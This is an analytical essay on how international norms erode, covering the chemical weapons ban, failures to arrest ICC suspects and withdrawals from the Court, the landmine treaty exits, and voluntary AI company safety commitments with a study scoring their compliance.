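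The OPCW has grown stronger in most respects. It can now name perpetrators, it has suspended a member, and the last declared stockpile, held by the United States, was destroyed by 2023. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions left over from Assad's programme, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. But the OPCW's new powers have not yet changed a violator's conduct. In November 2026 the EU argued that the OPCW should use its mandate to assign blame in Ukraine without delay and that the norm could otherwise lose credibility, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU calls on Russia to stop using chemical weapons against Ukrainians*.

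Public statements may also overstate private support for the norm. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tested this with three list experiments on Americans. In a list experiment, people in one random group see several harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group also sees a sensitive statement, such as support for using chemical weapons. For example, if the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference implies that about 30 per cent support the sensitive statement, although no individual has revealed a view. If only 18 per cent say so when asked directly, about 12 per cent are hiding their opinion.

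Blair and colleagues found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misreport their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. They hide their views because they expect disapproval, so the norm restrains what they say even though they don't believe in it. Such support could be fragile. If a popular leader defended the use of gas, people who had stayed silent might discover how many others agreed with them, and some might speak up. Opinions would then spread through the same threshold process as defections.

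*What Americans (Really) Believe About Chemical Weapons* (Schwartz, Chu and Blair, 2022), which summarizes the experiments for a wider audience, suggests that private commitment to the norm may be waning. The experiments can't show a decline without earlier ones to compare them with. They also measure the views of ordinary Americans, while the governments that have used gas since 1980 did so without consulting their voters.

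### Outrage or poor weapons

Scholars disagree about why so few states use chemical weapons. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argued in 1996 that military calculation couldn't explain it and that a taboo did. If they are right, outrage at each violation helps to maintain the taboo. The historian Bret Devereaux has argued that modern armies gave up gas because it isn't much use to them. Their soldiers have masks and keep moving, the wind is unreliable, and high explosives do more damage for the same weight. On that view, the norm has survived mostly because states give up little military advantage by obeying it.

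All three violators used gas in conditions where it works. Many of the Iranians were poorly protected infantry attacking in large numbers. Syrian civilians were sheltering from bombs in basements, where chlorine collects because it is heavier than air. The Ukrainians were dug in, and cheap drones could drop gas grenades into their trenches. This pattern fits Devereaux's argument that the best-equipped armies have not gone back to gas. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a related finding by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang that states lose much of their interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones.

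Outrage has often failed to restrain the violators themselves. Iraq faced little outrage until 1988 and used more gas as its war with Iran went on. Despite much greater outrage at Assad's attacks, his government kept using chlorine for more than four years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Still, low military value can't explain everything. Many governments since 1993 have fought rebels who had no gas masks, and almost none have used chlorine, even though any water treatment plant has some. It also doesn't explain why Assad, after 2013, risked keeping a hidden supply of sarin but used it much less often than chlorine, which is less deadly and easier to deny. That choice makes more sense if he was trying to avoid causing enough outrage to bring another threat of bombing.

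There is also some experimental evidence that people object to the weapon itself. In January 2023 Allison and colleagues described hypothetical military strikes to 1,046 American adults, randomly varying the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths affected support most. But with deaths and effectiveness held constant, people still preferred conventional strikes and cluster munitions to chemical weapons, and chemical weapons to biological and nuclear ones. Some chose a less effective or more lethal strike to avoid a weapon they disliked. Allison and colleagues expect people to object much less to tear gas, because police use it legally.

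The two explanations also overlap. Gas is of little use to most armies today partly because the convention made them destroy their stocks, close their factories and stop training to use it. A government that wanted to copy Assad would have to rebuild the industry in secret to obtain a weapon that works mainly against unprotected people. In the repeated game, this keeps T, the temptation to defect, low for most states, so even weak punishment can be enough to deter them.

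This protection is weakest for the part of the ban that covers tear gas. Armies can get it easily, it provokes little horror, and drones have made it useful against trenches.

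## Failures to arrest suspects wanted by the International Criminal Court

On 2 September 2024 Vladimir Putin flew to Mongolia, a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued a warrant for his arrest in March 2023. He left the next day without being arrested. The breach was easy to establish because Mongolia's president received him in public.

The Court has prosecuted individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity since 2002. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, has 125 parties. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not among them, so they can host suspects without breaching the treaty.

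### What members owe the Court

The Court has no police, so it asks its members to arrest suspects and hand them over. A government that foresees a difficulty must consult the Court without delay under Article 97 of the Statute. Maia (2026), in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?*, analyses a June 2026 ruling on a consultation by an unnamed member that was considering hosting peace talks Putin might attend. The judges answered that consulting them does not suspend the duty to arrest or entitle a member to ignore it. They said they might take the host's duties under the UN Charter into account when judging a failure to arrest if the United Nations convened the talks, but that talks convened by anyone else would in principle be no excuse.

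Article 87(7) lets the judges make a formal finding that a member did not do what the Court asked, if they conclude that the failure was grave enough to prevent the Court from doing its work. They can then refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where the members meet every year, or to the UN Security Council if the Council had sent them the case.

The Assembly can discuss and criticise the failure but cannot penalise it. After the judges ruled against Tajikistan in March 2026, Courthouse News' *ICC* (2026) reported that the country faced censure at most. A member can lose its vote for falling two years behind with its dues, but not for failing to arrest a suspect.

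### Hosts that let suspects go

In 2009 the Court issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over crimes in Darfur. His visits abroad in the following years were the first test of members' duty to arrest suspects. He traveled to Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, all members of the Court, and none arrested him. The judges reported most of these countries to the Assembly and the Security Council, but neither body punished any of them. Malawi argued that a sitting head of state is immune from arrest abroad and that the African Union had told its members not to cooperate.

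The later findings went much the same way:

| Host | Suspect and visit | Finding of breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Al-Bashir, June 2015 | July 2017 | No referral |
| Jordan | Al-Bashir, March 2017 | December 2017, upheld in 2019 | Referral, reversed on appeal |
| Mongolia | Putin, September 2024 | October 2024 | Referral; the Assembly took note |
| Italy | Osama Almasri Njeem, January 2025 | October 2025 | Referral in January 2026 |
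| Hungary | Benjamin Netanyahu, April 2025 | July 2025 | Referral; Hungary was already leaving |
| Tajikistan | Putin, October 2025 | March 2026 | Referral; talks with the Assembly's bureau |

South Africa, Jordan, Mongolia and Tajikistan all cited immunity to justify not arresting suspects. Article 27 of the Rome Statute says that a suspect's official position doesn't bar the Court from exercising its jurisdiction. Mongolia argued that customary international law still forbade its police to arrest the president of a country that had never joined the Court.

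Weatherall (2025), a lawyer at the US State Department, thinks this conflict is real. *Finding Under art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute* points out that standing trial before an international court differs from being seized by another country's police, and that Article 27 does not settle the second. In al-Bashir's case, the judges could rely on a Security Council resolution that obliged Sudan to cooperate. Russia would veto any such resolution about Putin, so the judges went further in Mongolia's case and held that a member's duty to the Court overrides its duties to another state.

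Mongolia did not help its case by asking for consultations only three days before Putin arrived and not explaining its difficulty with the request until the day he landed. The judges referred the case mainly because Mongolia gave no sign that it would act differently next time. In December 2024 the Assembly noted the finding, urged members to consult the Court effectively and kept the subject on its agenda. Other members and the European Union had spoken up for the Court, and according to Human Rights Watch (2025) they also told Mongolia privately that they were disappointed, but nobody followed this condemnation with a penalty.

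Mongolia accepted the Court's authority and argued only that the duty to arrest suspects did not cover Putin, so the dispute was about how the duty applied. Even if every member state accepted that argument, members would still have to arrest former presidents and militia commanders wanted by the Court.

Italian police arrested Almasri, a Libyan prison official wanted by the Court, in Turin. Two days later, the government flew him home on a state aircraft. The justice minister blamed errors in the warrant, but according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Italy had not consulted the Court about them. The judges voted two to one to refer Italy's case. The dissenter thought any referral should go to the Security Council, which had sent the Libyan case to the Court.

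Hungary went further than any other host. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's chief of staff had argued that Hungary ratified the Statute but never made it part of Hungarian law. This is a poor excuse, because the Vienna Convention does not let a state use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. During Netanyahu's visit, Orbán's government also announced that Hungary would leave the Court, which he accused of having become "political" (Associated Press, *Hungary's parliament votes to remain a member of the International Criminal Court*, 2026).

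### Trips that suspects avoided, and arrests

In 2015 al-Bashir flew out of a South African military airbase while a court in Pretoria was hearing a case about his arrest. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal later held that the government had acted unlawfully. South Africa acted very differently when it was due to host Putin at the BRICS summit in August 2023. The government consulted the ICC, which confirmed the duty to arrest him. The government then applied for a domestic warrant, and Putin stayed away. Weatherall takes this as a sign that other hosts, such as Mongolia, could improve too. That seems optimistic for Mongolia, which depends on Russia for nearly all its fuel, but the South African case suggests that a finding without a penalty can matter where local courts will enforce the duty.

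Malawi changed its position even faster, giving up an African Union summit in 2012, under a new president, rather than receive al-Bashir. Putin also skipped the 2025 BRICS summit in Brazil, and one of his advisers cited the warrant. That September, Netanyahu's plane took a long detour to New York to avoid most of Europe's airspace, apparently as a precaution. Such episodes are easy to undercount because there is no record of trips that were never planned, while failures to arrest are photographed and lead to court rulings.

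Some governments do hand suspects over. In July 2025 Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri, who is accused of crimes at the same Libyan prison as Almasri, and surrendered him that December. Italy and Germany faced nearly the same choice within six months of each other and made opposite decisions. Italy relies on Libya to hold back migrants, which probably explains some of the difference.

The best-known arrest was made by a country that had left the Court. Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines in 2019, when he was president and the Court was examining killings in his "drug war". His successor's government arrested him in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, where his trial opened on 30 November 2026. The withdrawal did not protect him, because the Court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. But Duterte was no longer in office, and his family had fallen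 out with the new president. No government has arrested a sitting foreign head of state for the Court.

### The governments that decided to leave

Until 2025 only Burundi and the Philippines had completed a withdrawal. Eight more governments then set out to leave:

| Country | Formal step | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Notice in June 2025, withdrawn in 2026 | The Court had become political |
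| Niger | Notice on 18 June 2026 | "Neocolonial repression" |
| Burkina Faso and Mali | Notice on 24 June 2026 | The same joint statement as Niger |
| Venezuela | Notice announced on 24 July 2026 | Bias against African and Latin American countries |
| Chad | Announced on 27 July 2026 | "Limited and uneven" results and a focus on Africa |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | Announced in September 2026 | "Increasing irrelevance" |
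| Tajikistan | Notice on 20 November 2026 | "Politicization" |

The dates for the three Sahel countries come from Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026). Their military governments announced in September 2025 that they would withdraw from the court but waited nine months to notify the UN.

These withdrawals are lawful, and each takes effect after a year. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) notes that the Court's 125 members still include the seven that are leaving. Under Article 127, a departing state must keep cooperating in proceedings that began before its exit takes effect. Tajikistan remains a party until 20 November 2027, so it committed another breach when it failed for a second time to arrest Putin, who was in the country on the day it gave notice.

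Hungary remained a member of the court. Orbán lost power in 2026, and on 27 May, six days before the country's withdrawal was due to take effect, parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States has opposed the Court since the beginning. *Structural Interference* (Vásquez Cobo, 2026) recounts that early US threats to cut members' military aid rested on a 2002 law. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the Court's staff, after the Court issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio began a campaign to "dismantle" the Court and urged members to leave. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the Court as a whole, but licensed routine dealings with it until April 2027.

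Chad is the clearest case of a government leaving under US pressure. Its foreign minister said that an American official had asked Chad on 23 July to reconsider its membership, according to Associated Press' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Chad announced its exit four days later. The Court was not investigating crimes in Chad, though it was interviewing refugees from Darfur there. Naoero announced its withdrawal on the day Trump told the UN General Assembly that countries should quit. Reuters' *Trump tells countries to quit ICC. Few follow his lead* found that no other government followed him that week, and that many, particularly in Europe, defended the Court.

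American pressure explains the Sahel decisions much less well. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali announced them ten months before Rubio's campaign, and all three had turned away from the West and towards Russia. Tajikistan left during the campaign, but it is a close Russian ally. A human rights advocate quoted in The Insider's *Tajikistan moves to withdraw from International Criminal Court after Putin’s visit* (2026) said its president had chosen his patron over the treaty. Diplomats say Russia is also lobbying members to leave.

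The pressure may also change the rule for states that remain members. When the Assembly met in The Hague on 30 November 2026, members were divided over how to respond. According to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), diplomats had circulated the idea of ending the Court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. This change would turn Mongolia's excuse into law. It would need a two-thirds vote of the members and then ratification, and the first vote could hardly come before December 2027.

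The Assembly elected a Romanian diplomat as its next president on its opening day, Mediafax's *Un român va conduce Adunarea care va alege șase judecători* (2026) reported. The Assembly was due to debate non-cooperation on 5 December and finish on 7 December, so at the start of December it was not yet known whether members would do more about Tajikistan than they had about Mongolia.

### Fear of prosecution

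Several of the departing governments had reason to fear the Court. Burundi left in 2017 while facing scrutiny over crimes against humanity, and the Philippines later left for much the same reason. The Court has been investigating crimes in Mali since 2013 and in Venezuela since 2021. Tajikistan could face questions about its 2022 border fighting with Kyrgyzstan and its violent suppression of protests in Gorno-Badakhshan.

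Exposure seems to be a better explanation of which governments leave than of when they leave. Venezuela stayed for almost five years after the investigation began. In December 2025, while Nicolás Maduro, an opponent of Washington, was still president, its parliament took steps to repeal the Statute, according to Anews' *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw* (2026). The formal exit came only in July 2026, after American forces had captured Maduro and left a government that depended on the United States. The legal scholar Mark Kersten, in Justice in Conflict's *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (2026), thinks Venezuela was both doing what Washington wanted and preparing for possible warrants. The two motives can't be separated in this case. The Assembly also complicated the timing by removing the Court's chief prosecutor for serious misconduct on 24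 July, the same day that Venezuela announced its notice.

### Whether the unpunished failures did the damage

If governments were leaving the Court because hosts go unpunished for failing to arrest suspects, some of them should say that the Court no longer matters. Naoero said nearly that, and Chad complained of poor results, but both spoke after an American request and neither mentioned Mongolia or Hungary. The other governments mostly accused the Court of doing too much to the wrong people, which fits poorly with the idea that they were leaving because nobody obeys it.

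Another problem with this explanation is that a government that can ignore a warrant without consequences has little reason to leave the court. South Africa tried to withdraw in 2016, after its own courts had ruled against it over al-Bashir, and gave up the attempt the next year. Tajikistan left eight months after the judges ruled against it. In both cases, the rulings seem to have made membership uncomfortable even without a penalty.

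Unpunished failures to arrest suspects could more plausibly weaken the duty to arrest than the court's membership. Tajikistan is the best evidence. It saw Mongolia host Putin without penalty, received him 13 months later, offered the same defence as Mongolia and then received him again. But Tajikistan depends on Russia, which gave it a strong reason to host Putin regardless of what happened to Mongolia. If impunity alone were enough to weaken the duty, Putin should have been able to travel almost anywhere, since many governments had hosted al-Bashir unpunished. Yet Mongolia and Tajikistan are the only members known to have received Putin since the warrant was issued, and both would have had much to lose by arresting him.

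## The landmine ban and armies that never joined it

Mongolia and Tajikistan hosted Putin largely because they depend on Russia. Five countries that border Russia have left the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia. Russian forces have mined Ukraine on a scale unmatched in any war for decades, but Russia never joined the treaty, so there was no breach of it to punish.

The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The treaty still allows mines that only a vehicle sets off and mines that a soldier detonates by command.

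Nobody inspects the treaty's members. A state that suspects another can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, but much of the public evidence comes from yearly reports such as *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups. ICBL researchers stay out of war zones, so they probably miss some use of mines. The ICBL also wants every state to join the treaty, which may bias its judgments of how useful mines are.

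In November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaign's next report. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside it, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Most of the world's largest armies therefore belong to states that have never joined the treaty.

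### Whether the norm restrained outsiders

Campaigners argue that the landmine ban has influenced states that never signed it. Speaking for Norwegian People's Aid, Matúšů (2026), in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, credited the treaty with stigmatizing landmines far beyond its member states.

The United States is the best example of a country that largely observed the treaty without joining it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it made no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. It also paid more than any other country for mine clearance. However, the United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that decision. American troops also spent most of those years fighting insurgents, and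 minefields are of little use against them.

The restraint weakened once American officials saw a need for mines. In late 2024 President Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, despite his own 2022 policy against such transfers. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographical limits on American use. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the campaign's latest report, according to which American forces may have scattered mines over parts of Iran in March 2026, though that evidence concerns antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't ban.

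Figures for other countries are just as mixed:

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly vote on the treaty | 142 for, none against, 18 abstaining (1997) | 173 for, 1 against, 14 abstaining (2024) |
| Non-parties that make mines or keep the option | 12 (2025 report) | 15 (2026 report) |
| Non-parties whose forces used mines | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia (2025 report) | The same four, possibly the United States (2026 report) |
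| People killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war | 6,279 (2024) | 6,929 (2025) |

The vote looks like the strongest evidence for the norm, though countries can support the resolution, which urged every state to join the treaty, without being committed to the ban. The treaty had 164 parties in December 2024, so at least nine countries outside it voted in favour. One of them was Singapore, which argues that a blanket ban may be counterproductive. The five countries that later left the treaty had also regularly voted for the resolution. In October 2024 Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in urging all states to join without delay, and less than six months later its prime minister announced preparations to leave.

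The small number of users is also hard to interpret. Only four of the 31 states then outside the treaty used mines in the period the 2025 report covers, but most of the others were not at war. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999, so the norm has not visibly restrained it.

Casualties are even worse evidence. The total rose by 650 in 2025, and Syria accounted for 587 of that, as refugees returning after the fall of Assad walked on land that armies and rebels had mined years earlier. The total also includes victims of unexploded shells and of improvised mines, many of which armed groups lay. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* puts the toll from improvised mines at 1,530. More worryingly, the number of people killed or injured by factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540,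 the most since 2011. Some of those mines were old too, but the increase is consistent with more use by armies.

### The five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

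No country had withdrawn from the landmine ban before 2025. A member must give six months' notice to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February.

If a state is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. The rule is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it, but it also gives a government that expects war a reason to leave early. Finland's explanation for withdrawing fits that incentive well.

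The exits have already led to new production plans. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* reports that Lithuania has discussed production with Poland and Ukraine, and that Latvia reportedly hopes to use EU funds for its purchases. Polish prime minister Donald Tusk wants to be able to mine the border within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report. Human Rights Watch does not list any of the five departing countries as having used mines, so for now the change is limited to arsenals.

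### Whether the mines are worth having

Poland's main argument for leaving the landmine ban draws on Ukraine's experience. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, claims that Ukrainian forces used almost three million antipersonnel mines at the start of the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians. She argues that mines would appear on Polish soil in any war, and that the only question was whether all of them would be Russian.

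The second point is reasonable, because a country that gives up mines hoping to keep its fields safe afterwards gains less if an invader will mine them anyway. The first point is much weaker. If it were true, Ukraine, a party to the treaty, would have broken it on an enormous scale in 2022, but the ICBL found no clear evidence of how many mines Ukraine had used. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told reporters in Warsaw that nobody had produced data during the withdrawal process showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. Military experts cited by Portal Obronny credit a combination of several layers of defences.

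The withdrawing countries' own armies had also doubted the need to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they didn't regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against withdrawal. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued that mines add only a little to other obstacles, that they don't work well against mechanised infantry, and that soldiers have to watch a minefield day and night. The commander of Estonia's forces told parliament in December 2024 that Estonia could defend itself without leaving.

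The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with the sceptics. Writing for the ICRC, Tollefsen and Evans argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology has made these mines much less relevant, while the harm to civilians remains severe. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected the idea of a "safe" mine and warned in ICRC (2025) that the consensus against the weapon was "starting to fracture". The ICRC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Latvian and Estonian generals do not.

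Croatia's interior minister, Davor Božinović, told the treaty's members that he understood why some countries had left, but that minefields had not decided the outcome of Croatia's offensives in 1995, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje*. Croatia finished clearing its known minefields in 2026, having destroyed more than 63,000 antipersonnel mines at a cost of over €1.2 billion, or roughly €19,000 per mine. Mines have killed or injured more than 600 people there since 1996.

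Those harms give a country that can choose whether to lay mines a strong reason not to. They're less persuasive to a government that expects an invasion, because losing the war would be far worse. That government needs to know how much antipersonnel mines add to a defense that already has antivehicle mines, artillery and drones, and neither side of the debate has published good evidence on that.

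### How Russia's conduct changed its neighbours' choice

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, did not violate it by using mines. Russia has, however, accepted a weaker agreement that regulates mines without banning them, and the laws of war also forbid attacks on civilians. Some of its conduct probably broke those rules. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) describes Russian drones that scattered mines in and around Kherson, killing dozens of civilians.

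The neighbours therefore learned something about what staying in the treaty could cost them, but nothing new about how its members punish cheating. Suppose mines would spare Arland $10 billion of damage in an invasion, and leaving the treaty would cost it $200 million a year in purchases, accidents and lost goodwill. Arland should leave if it puts the yearly chance of an invasion above 2 per cent, and stay if it puts it lower. If the generals are right and mines would spare it only $2 billion, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

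Russia's war could have affected both parts of this calculation, the likelihood of an invasion and the usefulness of mines against it. The invasion made another one seem more likely, and the fighting persuaded some politicians that mines work. The calculation doesn't include how many other states use mines or the chance of punishment for using them. Sanctions on Russia for its mines alone would have done little to keep Finland in the treaty. A defeat or penalty severe enough to make a second invasion unlikely might have done much more.

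Reciprocity also works differently in the landmine ban than in nuclear arms control. Polish officials complained of a military asymmetry with Russia, but a Russian promise to give up mines would not have protected Poland from Russian tanks. Russia's neighbours were reacting mainly to the danger of invasion, and mines were one of several possible defences against it.

This explanation does not account well for the timing. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, yet the first four governments waited three years to recommend leaving, and the Estonian commander still saw no need to leave three months before they did. The governments may have come to doubt American protection. Donald Trump, who had often questioned America's commitments to its allies, returned to office in January 2025. This is only a guess, since the ministers' statement blamed Russia and Belarus.

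Another possibility is that each government found it easier to leave because others were leaving too. Four of them jointly announced their recommendation to withdraw, and Finland followed within two weeks. If so, this is a small example of the threshold model, in which one state's exit makes the next more likely. But all five faced the same threat and might have left even without coordinating. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right.

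### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine couldn't leave the landmine ban because it was at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which, according to a draft law, would last until the war with Russia ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine is still bound and its use of mines is a breach.

Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. When Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty, it argued, it had a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States, made in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, that they would not use force against it, and Russia's invasion had destroyed that assurance.

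The ICBL replies that Article 73 of the same convention rules out this argument during armed conflict, but Article 73 only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The campaign argues more convincingly that Article 62 requires a change the parties didn't foresee, and the parties to the mine treaty plainly foresaw war. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and prevents members from leaving during a conflict.

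In June 2024, and again in June 2025, Ukraine told other members of the treaty that it was complying and was investigating reports that its troops had used mines. A month after the second statement, it claimed a right to suspend the rules. Ukraine didn't argue that other countries should be free to use mines, but as with the torture ban, claiming an exception for emergencies challenges the core of a norm that allows none.

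By November 2026 the campaign had documented Ukrainian mines made with 3D printers and dropped from drones. Ukraine had also been in breach since 2010, when it missed its deadline for destroying its old stocks. Several governments sent the UN formal objections to the suspension. At their meeting in December 2025, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, which had stayed away, to engage with them. Nobody imposed a penalty, and Ukraine received 28 per cent of all funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025. Cutting that funding would have punished civilians for their government's breach.

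Norwegian People's Aid warned that the suspension could have serious consequences far beyond the landmine ban (NPA, 2025). The concern is understandable because almost any country under attack could say that it had expected peace when it signed. Withdrawal sets a less dangerous precedent, since it requires notice and members already fighting remain bound by their wartime duties.

### How far the damage has spread

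Eight of the treaty's 166 members at the end of November 2025 had a land border with Russia, counting the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A year later their record looked very different from everyone else's:

| Members in November 2025 | Number | Left | Tried to suspend | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordering Russia | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| All others | 158 | 0 | 0 | 158 |

The two neighbours that stayed are Belarus, Russia's ally, and Norway. Norway belongs to NATO and has reason to fear Russia too, but its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with roughly 1,300 for Finland. Norway may also be more attached to the ban because diplomats adopted the treaty's text in Oslo. It was one of at least 22 members that publicly expressed concern about the withdrawals. Romania and Moldova, which border Ukraine, have also stayed.

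In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers had lost a foot or leg. Both countries belong to the mine ban treaty, so laying new mines would be a breach. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but an expert who had worked there told Reuters that those in the photographs had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand asked for an explanation through the UN, presented its evidence to 40 diplomats in Geneva, and stayed in the treaty. Its army is much stronger than Cambodia's, which made restraint less risky for it than for Estonia.

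Lebanon even joined during a war. Its government had cited the security situation as an obstacle for two decades, but it deposited its accession on 1 May 2026, and the treaty took effect for it on 1 November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Lebanon says it has never made or exported antipersonnel mines, and old mines still contaminate its land, so it probably gave up less by joining than Finland would have by staying. Still, a government that thought the norm was collapsing would have had little reason to join then.

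Most members reacted mildly to the withdrawals, which is a weaker sign of support for the norm. Only 22, about one in seven, objected publicly, although the African Group also criticised the withdrawals. In the final report of their December 2025 meeting, members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The ICBL thought the general response had been muted. Some members probably held back out of sympathy for countries near Russia. The withdrawals were also lawful, so members had less to condemn than in Ukraine's case.

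The next meeting opened in Geneva on 30 November 2026, and the Red Cross used it to call for condemnation of any use of antipersonnel mines by anyone (ICRC 2026). By then the members also had to consider a possible new trade in mines. Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, had said that Polish mines might go to Ukraine, Vesti Kavkaza reported, and other officials had mentioned sales to allies. Any ally still in the treaty would have to leave it or break it to buy them.

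## Safety commitments by AI companies

An AI company can usually drop a safety promise by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas Finland had to give six months' notice to leave the landmine ban. Because these promises come from companies and mostly have no legal force, they are only partial evidence about treaties between states. Unlike states, companies also have a government above them that can order them to keep their promises.

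The comparison is still useful because only a handful of companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). These companies watch each other closely, and each has reason to fear that a rival will get ahead by skipping a precaution.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more firms signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

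The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so companies that didn't build such models had no commitments to keep. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Neither version created a way to monitor the companies or penalise them.

The next set of promises was more international. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists firms from Europe, the Middle East and Asia among them, including China's Zhipu. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

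The commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to define what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its limit. This is the nearest thing the industry has to a common rule, but each company sets its own limits, much as each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement. There was again no penalty for companies that broke their commitments.

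At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### How the signatories scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

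| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

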